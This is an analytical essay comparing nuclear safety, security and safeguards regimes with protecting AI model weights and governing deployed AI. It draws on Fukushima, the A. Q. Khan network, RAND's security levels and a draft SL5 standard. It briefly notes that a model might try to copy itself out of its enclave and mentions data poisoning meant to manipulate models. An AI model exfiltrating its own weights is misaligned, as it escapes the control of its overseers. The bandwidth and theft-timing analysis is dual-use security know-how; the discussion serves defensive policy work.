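Sabotage is a security event with safety consequences. If it releases radiation, the conventions on early warning and assistance apply just as they would after an accident. Many of the same defences protect against both sabotage and accidents. A containment building that holds radioactive material in also keeps attackers out, and backup pumps force a saboteur to destroy several machines instead of one. Accidents and natural disasters can also weaken security. According to the US National Academies, the 2011 earthquake and tsunami badly damaged Fukushima's security infrastructure as well as its safety systems, and the damage lasted for days to weeks.

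Guards need safety analysts to tell them which rooms a saboteur would want to reach, because a floor plan doesn't show this. The analysts have already worked out which combinations of failures would damage the core, and they can convert that list into a list of rooms, a procedure known as vital area identification. The table shows a hypothetical plant where two pumps cool the reactor and either one is enough.

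| How the cooling could stop | Where a saboteur would have to go |
|---|---|
| Both pumps break | Room 1 and Room 2 |
| The control cabinet for both pumps breaks | Room 3 |
| The power cables for both pumps burn | Room 4 |

To block every route to a cooling failure, the guards have to protect Rooms 3 and 4 and either Room 1 or Room 2. If the designers had run the two cables through separate rooms, a saboteur would have needed to reach both, and a fire would have been less likely to destroy them together.

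The conversion can miss targets because safety analysts usually leave out extremely unlikely failures. If the control cabinet fails by chance only once in ten million years, an analyst might drop it from the list, but a saboteur with an axe could break it in a minute. Williams and colleagues see the same problem with "passive" safety systems, which cool a reactor without pumps or operators. These systems have no moving parts that can fail, so a standard safety analysis may omit them, and the guards would not learn that the systems need protection.

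### Doors, gunfire and visitors

A steel door that delays an attacker also delays a fire crew, and may trap workers inside. The IAEA's safety advisory group lists several such conflicts between security and safety. Guards may choose firing positions from which their bullets would hit safety equipment. Heavy bunkers make routine maintenance harder. Electricians who cut the power to work on a circuit may switch off the security cameras.

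The group advises safety and security specialists to look for such conflicts together while they can still change the design. They could, for example, choose firing positions that do not face the pumps. In an attack, security forces should consult the operator before acting on the site, except in urgent situations that both the forces and the operator have planned for. If a conflict is unavoidable, the group recommends the option with the lowest overall risk to the public.

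That last rule is sensible but hard to apply. Engineers can estimate how often a fire will block a building's only exit much better than anyone can estimate how often attackers will try to get in through a second one. The group says that probabilistic methods are difficult to apply to security, so decisions about such doors will often depend on judgement. Whoever has the final say will tend to give more weight to the danger they know best.

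Inspections create a different conflict, because safety and security staff want to keep people away from nuclear material while inspectors need to reach it. *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Sanders, Pope and colleagues, 2015) reviews the standard safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol clause by clause and rates where each clause might help or hinder safety and security. It rates unannounced inspections as conflicting with both, since guards have to admit a foreign inspector at short notice and staff have to keep the inspector away from dangerous radiation. Sanders and colleagues call their ratings subjective and say that the real conflicts depend on the plant.

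Safeguards can also conflict with the secrecy that security requires. Safeguards cameras may send data out of the plant to the IAEA, which gives hackers another possible way in. Inspectors also learn details of a plant's layout and operations that would be useful to an attacker. The Additional Protocol addresses this by allowing "managed access", which lets a state protect sensitive information and enforce its safety and security rules during a visit.

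But a government can have a real reason to keep inspectors out and also use it as an excuse, and the inspectors may be unable to tell whether it is doing so. Iran, for example, has cited the danger of further attacks in refusing normal inspections.

### The American order on losing large areas of a plant

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might crash an airliner into a nuclear plant. In February 2002 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a security order to plant operators. Its section B.5.b required them to prepare for explosions or fires that destroyed large areas of a plant, whatever the cause. Operators had to have equipment and staff ready, then plan how to keep the spent fuel pool, reactor core and containment building safe.

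This security order addressed a safety problem. The guards could not stop an airliner, so the plant needed a way to cool its fuel after the normal systems had failed. According to The Japan Times' *NRC briefed NISA on contingencies Tepco in dark* (2012), the associated guidance recommended that operators always have the training and equipment, including a source of direct current, to vent a reactor by hand during a total power failure. Venting lets steam out of the containment building before the pressure gets too high. An operator would need the same equipment if a flood cut the power.

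The NRC kept the contents of B.5.b secret because they might have helped terrorists.

### What Japan's regulator knew

NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, learned something about the American measures five years before the Fukushima accident. The fullest account is in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter in the final report of the Investigation Committee that the Japanese government set up.

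| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2002 | The NRC issues its order, including the secret section B.5.b |
| March 2006 | A deputy head of NISA visits the NRC and learns about American preparations for aircraft crashes |
| June 2006 | The NRC makes public that B.5.b exists, but not its contents |
| January 2007 | NISA obtains the material that the NRC showed during the 2006 visit |
| September 2007 | The NRC publishes a draft safety rule with similar requirements, which reveals the purpose of B.5.b |
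| May 2008 | NISA officials visit again; the NRC later refuses their request for the text of B.5.b |
| March 2009 | The NRC adds the similar requirements to its public safety rules |
| November 2009 | NISA completes a study of an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant |
| January 2011 | NISA adopts a plan to move step by step towards regulation |
| March 2011 | NISA asks the NRC for another meeting; the tsunami hits Fukushima |

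The NRC set strict conditions for its briefings. Akira Fukushima, a senior NISA official who attended one in 2008, told the Investigation Committee that visitors could not take notes or record the meeting. Another official, Tatsuya Taguchi, told The Japan Times that visitors could not discuss the contents with outsiders, including the power companies. NISA complied, so it shared nothing from the briefings with TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant.

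The two accounts differ on whether the Americans provided written material. Taguchi said they did not, whereas the Investigation Committee found that NISA obtained some in January 2007. Both may be partly right, because the committee says that NISA never had B.5.b but did hold some information on aircraft crashes, which it had to keep confidential under an agreement with the NRC. The committee also warned that the secrecy of the subject limited its investigation.

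American secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the main idea was public well before the accident. The NRC's draft rule, public from September 2007, showed that American plants had to be able to cool their fuel after losing large areas to fire or explosion. By March 2009, the public safety rules contained 14 points on firefighting, preventing fuel damage and limiting releases. NISA could have asked Japanese operators to prepare for the same situation without revealing anything it had heard in closed meetings.

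NISA officials gave the committee other reasons for the delay. They thought terrorism was less likely in Japan than in the United States. They also believed they needed a system for handling confidential information before they could involve the operators, and they did not expect to have one in place by the summer of 2011. In June 2010 NISA had concluded that plants did not need to be designed for an aircraft crash, because the estimated probability of an accidental crash was below one in ten million. That was a reasonable way to decide a safety question, but the estimate did not cover a hijacker deliberately flying into a reactor.

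NISA was also slow to act on open safety advice about similar dangers. Japanese preparations for severe accidents covered equipment failures inside the plant but not earthquakes, floods or other external events. In March 2007 a Japanese panel noticed that a draft IAEA guide included these events. Japan sent comments on the draft, but none about this difference. In 2008 an outside expert told officials that the preparations should take proper account of earthquakes, and by his account a NISA official replied that this was a long-term task. If NISA did not act on a published draft that covered floods, it might not have acted quickly on B.5.b even with permission to share it.

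The American information reached safety officials. Taguchi worked in NISA's safety technology department, and Fukushima was responsible for safety examination. Safety officials treated the measures as a secret about terrorism and had no way to turn them into instructions for the plants, so merging a security regulator with a safety regulator would not have fixed the problem.

### Whether the measures could have helped at Fukushima

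Japan's parliamentary commission on the accident, NAIIC, concluded that it "may have been preventable" if NISA had passed on the B.5.b measures and TEPCO had put them in place. Passing them on might not have been enough, since TEPCO had already failed to act on a known tsunami risk.

The measures would have addressed problems that workers faced that night. NAIIC found that workers tried to set up the venting by flashlight, using a manual whose diagrams had missing sections. The plant's director ordered preparations to vent Unit 1 at 12.06 a.m. on 12 March, and TEPCO opened the valves at 2.30 p.m., more than 14 hours later. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor building about an hour after that. Staff with a portable power supply and practice in venting by hand would probably have vented the reactor sooner.

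But faster venting would not have saved the core of Unit 1. TEPCO calculated that the damage had begun more than five hours before the director gave his order. Workers could have prevented it only by getting water into the reactor within the first few hours, in the dark and among wreckage. The cores of Units 2 and 3 lasted longer, so portable pumps and batteries had a better chance of saving them.

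The equipment would also have needed to survive the tsunami. B.5.b dealt with fires and explosions in part of a plant, whereas the tsunami cut the power to four reactors at once. Pumps and batteries kept near sea level would have flooded, and a set intended for one reactor might not have been enough for several. NAIIC also concluded that, given the poor training and preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was lost. That is compatible with its statement about B.5.b, because the order required better preparation. Still, the evidence supports only the claim that the measures could have reduced the disaster, not that they would have prevented it.

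The NRC released detailed guidance on B.5.b in May 2011, two months after the Fukushima accident. Japan's new regulator now requires plants to build special facilities against terrorist attack. In October 2025 it was still hearing operators' requests for more time to finish them, according to JAIF's *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* (2025).

### The "3S" approach

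Considering safety, security and safeguards together is known as "3S". Japan promoted this approach internationally at the summit of the G8 industrial countries that it hosted in July 2008, two months after NISA's officials attended the American briefing without taking notes.

In practice, 3S usually means coordinating safety, security and safeguards rather than applying a single set of rules. Designers and regulators look for points where the three fields affect each other, then remove conflicts and use one measure for several purposes where they can. Sanders and colleagues argue that specialists had mostly studied the fields in pairs, such as safety with security. They also found few people with expertise in all three.

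The IAEA has moved slowly towards this. It issues safety standards and security guidance in separate series, with five specialist committees for safety and one for security. A task force with members from both sides began meeting in 2009 and proposed merging the series in the long term, under one commission. The agency has since set up a procedure for checking drafts in each series for conflicts with the other. But it had not merged the series by 2023, according to *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, the first joint report by its advisory groups on safety and security.

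The two advisory groups argue that separate cultures for safety and security were useful when security first became a priority, because it needed its own attention. They now suggest that the two fields might eventually share one culture, and they recommend that experts in each field train those in the other. But they concede that merging the two fields' fundamental principles is no simple solution, because the security document also contains detailed requirements for governments, which would still have to be put somewhere.

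Not all governments want closer integration of nuclear safety and security. More than 120 people from 64 countries discussed the interface between the two in Vienna in 2018. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* records that they reached no consensus on how to manage it, and that some countries intended to keep their existing arrangements.

### Reviewing small reactors

The best opportunity for 3S is in new designs. Developers used to leave security and safeguards until a plant was nearly complete, when moving a wall or adding a camera was expensive. Many small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections for assembly on site, are still being designed. A forum of national regulators set out 28 agreed positions on these reactors in the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023). The forum wants security and safeguards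 specialists on the design team and early talks with the IAEA about how inspectors will work.

This could matter, for example, in guarding small reactors. A plant that produces a tenth as much electricity as a large one earns much less, but it may face the same attackers. Designers would therefore like to keep fewer guards on site and rely more on outside police. Williams and colleagues judge that it is difficult to get outside forces to a plant within an hour, but much more realistic within eight. If saboteurs destroy the cooling system of a reactor that can safely go without cooling for a day, police have time to retake the site and engineers to restore the cooling. The reactor's safety design then provides some of the delay that would otherwise have to come from barriers.

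This works only against some attacks. A thief can leave with fuel long before the police arrive, however slowly the reactor heats up. The regulators' forum therefore says that developers who claim passive safety reduces their security risk must justify the claim in a security assessment.

Molten salt reactors also make inspection harder. Their fuel is liquid, and early research suggests that the error in measuring it could exceed a significant quantity. Inspectors would then have to rely more on seals and cameras. The operator already has to monitor the liquid for safety, and some of the same instruments could help inspectors account for it. The forum warns that the operator's and the inspectors' instruments must not interfere with each other. Inspectors also need a way to verify data from instruments that belong to the party they are checking.

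Regulators can review the fields jointly without a shared set of rules. The forum considered it neither realistic nor necessary to change the principles they use to assess each field. It wants regulators to review their higher-level guidance and make sure that specialists share information.

### How strong is the evidence for coordination?

Most of the evidence that coordination works is expert opinion and engineering examples. The case for using safety analysis to choose which rooms to guard is strong, because the logic is easy to follow and security specialists have no other good source for the information. A door that keeps attackers out and lets workers escape is also plainly better than a door that does only one of these.

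The larger claims are harder to support. Sanders and colleagues expect integration to save money and improve efficiency, but they say the subject needs a quantitative assessment. The two IAEA advisory groups think coordination may be easier when the staff work in one organisation, and they note that more countries are setting up single regulators. The groups do not show that these countries have had fewer accidents or thefts than countries with two regulators. Such a comparison would prove little, because serious events are rare and countries differ in many other ways.

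Fukushima is good evidence that failing to connect safety and security can have serious consequences, but it is only one case, and the accident had several other causes. It supports the modest conclusion that separate rules need a reliable way to pass urgent and secret information to the people who can use it. Separate rules for AI weights and AI use would need one too.

### Military material

All three regimes leave out most military activity, and with it most of the world's bomb material.

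The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts 430 of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium outside weapons use. If all 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium count as military, the military share by weight at the beginning of 2025 was

**(1,240 + 140) ÷ (1,240 + 570) = about 76 per cent.**

This figure is rough. Some of the uranium is for civilian research reactors, which makes the true share lower. But some of the 430 tonnes is plutonium that governments have declared surplus to their weapons programmes, and counting that as military would make the share higher.

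Measuring by weight also overstates the military share of the danger, because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium. If the uranium is 90 per cent enriched on average, the military stock contains about 62,000 significant quantities and the remaining plutonium about 54,000. By that measure, slightly more than half of the material is military.

Governments guard their weapons material under national rules, often with more force than a civilian plant could afford. The 2012 break-in at Y-12 showed that these measures do not guarantee good security. Foreign inspectors have no right to look for similar weaknesses.

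The standard safeguards agreement lets even countries without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than weapons, such as fuelling a submarine reactor. Some naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium, so a government could use a submarine programme to keep such uranium away from inspectors for years, although it would first have to make arrangements with the IAEA.

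### Stolen designs and the controls on exports

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied Urenco, an enrichment company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He had access to Urenco's centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers, and led the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. From the 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and European authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

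No inspector could have detected the original theft by measuring uranium, because none was missing. Police also couldn't recover the designs as they might recover a stolen container of plutonium. Urenco still had its originals, and nobody could be sure how many copies existed. This is probably the closest event in nuclear history to the theft of an AI model's weights. The IAEA now includes preventing the misuse of sensitive information in nuclear security, but the physical protection convention mainly covers nuclear material and the places that hold it.

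Export controls gave governments a second line of defence. A country with a centrifuge design still needs special steel, precise bearings and electronic equipment to build thousands of machines, and exporting countries can refuse to sell these goods. Supplier countries began to coordinate their controls after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme in 1991, the group extended its guidelines to "dual-use" goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

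Khan's network got around these controls by ordering parts from many companies and routing them through countries with weak laws. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components for Libya, and Dubai was a hub for shipments. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could do little about this because its guidelines apply only to its members and depend on each government to enforce them.

In April 2004 the United Nations Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups and to control exports of related materials. The IAEA's safety advisory group counts the resolution among the legal instruments of nuclear security, though it covers much more than guarding nuclear plants.

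Export controls can make a programme more expensive and delay it, which gives other governments time to notice it. They become less useful once a country learns to make the parts itself. Iran based its first centrifuges on a design from Khan's network and later developed better ones.

### The seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant

Russian troops captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, after fighting that set fire to a training building on the site. The plant has six reactors and is the largest in Europe. Ukrainian staff kept running it under the soldiers' control, and later that year Russia placed the plant under a subsidiary of its state nuclear company, Rosatom.

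Physical protection could not have prevented this, because an invading army is far stronger than the attackers a plant's guards prepare for, and Ukraine's own army had lost control of the area. The amended physical protection convention also leaves the actions of armed forces during an armed conflict to the laws of war.

The safety regime failed too, because Ukraine's regulator had lost control of the plant. All the reactors have been shut down since September 2022, which reduces the danger, but their fuel still needs cooling. Fighting has repeatedly cut the outside power lines, leaving the plant dependent on diesel generators. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 also drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water.

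At Zaporizhzhia, safeguards were in principle the least affected of the three regimes, since inspectors could still count the fuel. But the obvious concern was that a foreign army would cause an accident, not that it would divert fuel. Russia already has nuclear weapons and would gain little from stealing reactor fuel.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking a nuclear power station if the attack could release dangerous radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A station can lose this protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. The rule is mainly about attacks, so it does little to settle who should run a station after soldiers have captured it.

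The IAEA has kept staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022. In May 2023 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked both sides not to attack the plant and not to use it as a base for heavy weapons. His staff can report explosions, power cuts and shortages of workers, and their presence may discourage some attacks, but they cannot order the soldiers to leave.

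## How far does protecting AI weights resemble protecting nuclear material?

Stealing plutonium spares a bomb-maker the hardest part of the job, and stealing weights does much the same for someone who wants an advanced AI model. According to RAND (2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with a copy could therefore have produced a million words for under $7. This makes the physical protection of nuclear material the obvious guide for protecting weights. The methods are similar, but some of the nuclear ones rely on properties of plutonium that a computer file lacks.

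### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, introduced the five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways of gaining access to weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the site, and sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and abilities. Each security level describes the defences that should stop one class.

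| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by states with strong hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those states |

The researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each attack method against an average technology company, and used the scores to assign defences to levels. A defence against a method is included from the first level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods are probably beyond the three weakest classes but within reach of states, so a company aiming only for SL3 can skip the defences against them. The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states, which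 makes SL4 and SL5 less certain. RAND warns that the scores may understate the threat, because the public rarely hears about the most advanced operations.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with recent security reviews told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had described sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections.

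### The draft standard for SL5

The most detailed plan for reaching the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to let American AI companies switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 and updated the web edition on 4 June, still as version 0.1. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

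The attacker in the draft is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. It has a state's infrastructure and can spend years and up to $1 billion on the theft. The draft is intended mainly for a company whose AI can almost do AI research by itself, and which gains more from that research than from selling access to the model.

Such a company would keep its weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated groups of computers inside a network with no connection to the outside world. Each enclave is in a single facility. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed may run there, so researchers must do experimental programming elsewhere in the network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

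The whole network must be in rooms that meet a US intelligence standard for handling secrets. These rooms have radio shielding, normally no windows, and interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Guards have 5 or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how staff store the protected information. At least two cleared people must be present at all times. Any operation on the weights also needs approval from two people, including a custodian from the most strictly vetted group.

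The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a form modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire, and investigators interview people at the top two levels and their references. The company rescreens custodians every 13 months, and they also accept restrictions on later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues concede that a private company's vetting may be too weak against a foreign state, and that companies may need government help.

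An attacker could also tamper with equipment before it arrives, so the company should test a sample of its AI chips, look for counterfeits and use several suppliers where it can. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Data from outside must stay in a separate area until software has screened it for content designed to corrupt or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues say no available screening method is good enough against sophisticated attackers.

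### A point-by-point comparison

Many of these measures have a nuclear counterpart.

| Physical protection | Weight protection | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Design basis threat | RAND's attacker classes | Well in form, but a government sets the first and companies can choose among the second |
| Categories I to III | SL1 to SL5 | Partly: the categories grade the material, the levels grade the defences |
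| Walls and vaults that delay a thief | Limits on outbound bandwidth | Well, if someone detects the theft |
| Staff vetting and limits on what one person can do | The same | Very well |
| Material accountancy | Measuring the data that leaves an enclave | Poorly: copying leaves nothing missing |
| Recovery of stolen material | None | Not at all |

Protecting AI weights most resembles protecting nuclear material in the measures against insiders, because people in either industry can be bribed or threatened. Nevo, who led the RAND study, cites the US nuclear regulator as a precedent for the changes to employment law that stricter screening might need (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). In AI, the model itself is an additional insider. Thiergart and colleagues warn that it might try to copy itself out of the enclave, though their draft does not yet include measures specific to that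 danger.

The attacker classes match the design basis threat less well at the top of the scale. A nuclear plant's guards prepare for gangs and terrorists, and the state is responsible for defending against stronger attackers such as armies. SL5 requires a company to withstand another country's highest-priority operation. SL3 is therefore closer to what nuclear rules normally require of an operator, while SL4 and SL5 include work that those rules leave largely to governments. Nevo thinks a data centre that meets SL5 is unlikely without American government support. He says no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states.

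The classes may also become outdated quickly. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that researchers from a small Indian firm had broken into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. This does not show that they could have taken OpenAI's weights. But if AI does more of the hacking, the number of people in an operation will be a poorer measure of its strength. Governments keep the nuclear design basis threat under review for similar reasons, and someone would have to do the same for RAND's classes.

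The draft is also weak on outside checks. A company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that its rooms meet the standard. At Y-12, the American weapons site that three protesters broke into, officials had relied on contractors' assessments of themselves, which were far too favourable. Thiergart and colleagues list self-certification as an open question. Nevo proposes that American intelligence and military hackers test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every three months, sometimes with an insider's login. For Category I material, the IAEA recommends less frequent exercises, held yearly.

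### How a bandwidth limit delays a thief

The limit on outbound data works because weights are large. RAND puts the leading models in the range of terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit (one million bits) per second, copying it takes

**8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.**

The draft does not set a figure for the limit. The table shows how much the choice of limit matters, and what happens if the thief can first compress the file to a quarter of its size. The table assumes the thief has sole use of the connection.

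| Limit (megabits per second) | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy the compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 370 days | 93 days |
| 1 | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 2 days |
| 100 | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 33 minutes |

Detection makes this delay very valuable. If staff notice the copying after two days at one megabit per second, the thief has only about 2 per cent of the terabyte. They can then cut the connection in seconds, whereas guards need minutes to reach a vault. The fragment is also less useful to a thief than a small amount of plutonium, because he can't complete it with weights from another model the way he could add plutonium from another store.

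In physical protection, delay counts only after a sensor has detected the intruder, but Thiergart and colleagues describe the bandwidth limit as a hard cap that works even if nobody notices the theft. That is true only if copying takes so long that the weights are no longer worth stealing by the end. Weights lose their value much faster than plutonium, which stays usable in a bomb for thousands of years. Published open-weight models are only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so a thief who needed a year to copy a model might be able to download something as good before he finished. At one megabit per second, he might finish while the weights were still worth stealing.

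The limit does not stop an employee from carrying out a drive. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the draft also needs the doors, the custodians and the rule that nobody is alone in the room.

### Weights have to stay in use

A plutonium store can stay locked for months, but AI weights earn money only while they are loaded on chips and used to answer requests. RAND notes that customers expect to reach commercial models online at any time. This makes a tight bandwidth limit hard to keep.

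A word and the space after it take up about 48 bits, so a connection of one megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words a second. If each user receives 50 words a second, that is enough for about 400 users at once. This might suit a research group, but a popular service could have a million users at once and would need to send 2.4 billion bits a second. A thief who used all of that capacity could copy a terabyte in less than an hour. If the company divided the work among 100 data centres, copying a terabyte from any one of them would take almost four days, but the company would have 100 copies of the weights to guard. These figures are simplified, and real services also send images and computer code.

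The draft avoids the problem by banning outside connections. Under these rules, a company could use a model for its own research, but it could not sell online access to that model and still meet SL5. The strictest form of weight protection therefore suits a company that is not selling its best model. A commercial service would need a different design to reach the same level.

RAND offers a partial solution for commercial models. Most people and programs that use the weights don't need to read them directly, so a company can restrict users to interfaces that return the model's output and make the weights hard to copy. A thief could still attack those interfaces. Nuclear plants also have to use some of their dangerous material, but radiation makes their spent fuel hard to steal, and weights in use have no similar natural protection.

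AI weights are in constant use, which weakens the comparison with a vault. Nuclear methods such as detection, vetting and restricted access still help, but a company that sells access to its model has to accept more risk than the operator of a plutonium store. A rule that copied nuclear standards without allowing for this would in effect ban the company from selling access.

### A copy leaves no gap and cannot be recovered

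Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place. An employee who takes 50 grams of plutonium a day from a nuclear plant will eventually create a gap in the accounts, but an AI company whose weights had been copied could check its files every morning and find them all intact, so it has to monitor the copying itself. The nearest equivalent of material accountancy is measuring how much data leaves each enclave. A list of every authorised copy would also help, since RAND counts poorly guarded extra copies among the ways attackers could reach the weights.

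The larger difference is that stolen weights can't be reliably recovered. Police can undo a plutonium theft by finding the container, but if they seize a drive holding stolen weights, they can't tell whether the thief has already made another copy. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked and couldn't be recovered. The clearer case is probably Meta's language model, which appeared online in 2023.

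Governments may still be able to limit the damage after weights become public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work then, but only at the right chokepoints. Powerful computers are an obvious candidate, because nobody can run a large model without them. Controls on centrifuge parts followed the same logic after A. Q. Khan copied the designs. But centrifuge parts have few other uses, whereas many ordinary businesses need the computers that run AI models.

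The comparison with the preventive part of physical protection holds despite these two differences, but prevention has to be stronger for AI weights because stolen weights cannot be recovered. One duty that applies after a nuclear theft would also make sense for weights. The physical protection convention requires a state to inform other countries that appear to be affected by a theft. A similar warning about stolen weights would give other governments and companies time to prepare for misuse of the weights.

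### No agreed measure of a dangerous model

Nuclear security categories start with the mass of the material. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium are in Category I, whoever owns them. A terabyte of AI weights may hold a dangerous model or a harmless one. People can find out which only by testing what the model can do, and different tests may give different results.

RAND's levels do not solve this, because they describe how strong a defence is without specifying which models need it. The SL5 draft lets each company set its own threshold for which models to protect at that level, so two companies could follow the draft faithfully and still protect equally dangerous models very differently.

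*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that nuclear facilities have hazard categories while AI has no "common measuring stick". It calls for the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and other agencies to agree on AI hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and each would require its own protections.

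Such a scale would give AI weights the counterpart to nuclear thresholds that the comparison currently lacks. Six months seems optimistic for the testing, but an agreed scale could be useful without being perfect. Experts dispute the nuclear thresholds too, though they at least share a unit of measurement, the kilogram.

An AI scale would also have to change over time. A kilogram of plutonium stays in the same category no matter who else has some, but a secret model needs less protection once someone else has published an equally capable one. The model might need SL4 protection one year and very little the next.

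The lack of an agreed measure of danger for AI weights weakens the nuclear analogy more than any other difference. Without one, a regulator cannot copy the nuclear rule that determines who must have secure doors and staff vetting, though companies can still adopt both.

### Knowledge that leaks without the weights

A rival can also catch up without taking any weights, by learning how a company trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, which it calls "algorithmic insights". Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company using two-year-old methods would need eight times as much computing power for the same result.

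Insights are much harder to contain than weights. They are in code, documents and messages, and in the heads of researchers who talk at conferences or leave for another employer. Someone can read one off a screen. Limiting bandwidth does not help, because a 1,000-word description of a new method would pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection in about a twentieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for insights to escape. The experts they consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could exploit the ways that involve people, such as careless conversation.

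The main defence is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what their own work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels in addition to the levels for weights. The first two require little more than good ordinary practice, and the third adds formal data classification and an insider threat programme. The top two could involve isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and companies may need government help to reach them. Such limits would slow research more than securing the weights does, because they affect how people work all day.

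A company may reasonably protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of one that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, because it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights. But stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting an insight also requires protecting the models that use it.

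Khan's theft of centrifuge designs is the nuclear parallel to the theft of insights. Someone who steals an insight still needs data and a lot of computing power to train a model, just as Pakistan still had to build its centrifuges. A leaked insight is therefore less immediately dangerous than leaked weights, but its effects may last longer because the thief can use it in every later model. A regime confined to weights would also omit other assets that the SL5 draft already protects, which include research, software, and model outputs that could help a rival copy the model.

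## Could nuclear safeguards or safety rules be a model for governing deployed AI?

Nuclear physical protection is a useful guide to guarding model weights, but it offers little help against people who already have permission to use a model. Nuclear safety rules fit that problem better than safeguards do, although they were designed to prevent accidents rather than deliberate harm. Safeguards seem the natural comparison because they also deal with someone misusing what they lawfully have, and many proposals for governing AI take the IAEA as their model.

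### Who is the suspect?

Under nuclear safeguards, diversion means that a state removes lawfully held material from its permitted use. The word could describe three different events in AI, though this division is inferred from the nuclear definition. Suppose a company sells access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software.

A customer might open an account with an AI company to test his own firm's network, then use the model to break into a hospital. The AI company is on the defending side, and it can read his requests and close his account without asking anyone. IAEA inspectors have no such powers over a government. The customer is more like an insider at a nuclear plant who abuses authorised access than a government under safeguards.

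The company could also misuse its own model, for example by breaking into a competitor's network. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* gives a subtler example, in which a company disables an important safety feature because it is slowing down an effort to automate AI research. In both cases the company holding the model is the suspect, as the state holding nuclear material is under safeguards, so the company's own records are weak evidence. But a company is subject to a government, which can send its own inspectors. Foreign inspectors are necessary only if that government might be involved.

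Finally, a state could break an agreement with other states. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) describes a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. If a government secretly ordered a company to exceed the cap, other members could not rely on that government's regulators to report it. This is the case that nuclear safeguards resemble. The article adds that it also matters which outsider does the inspecting, because a country with leading AI companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals.

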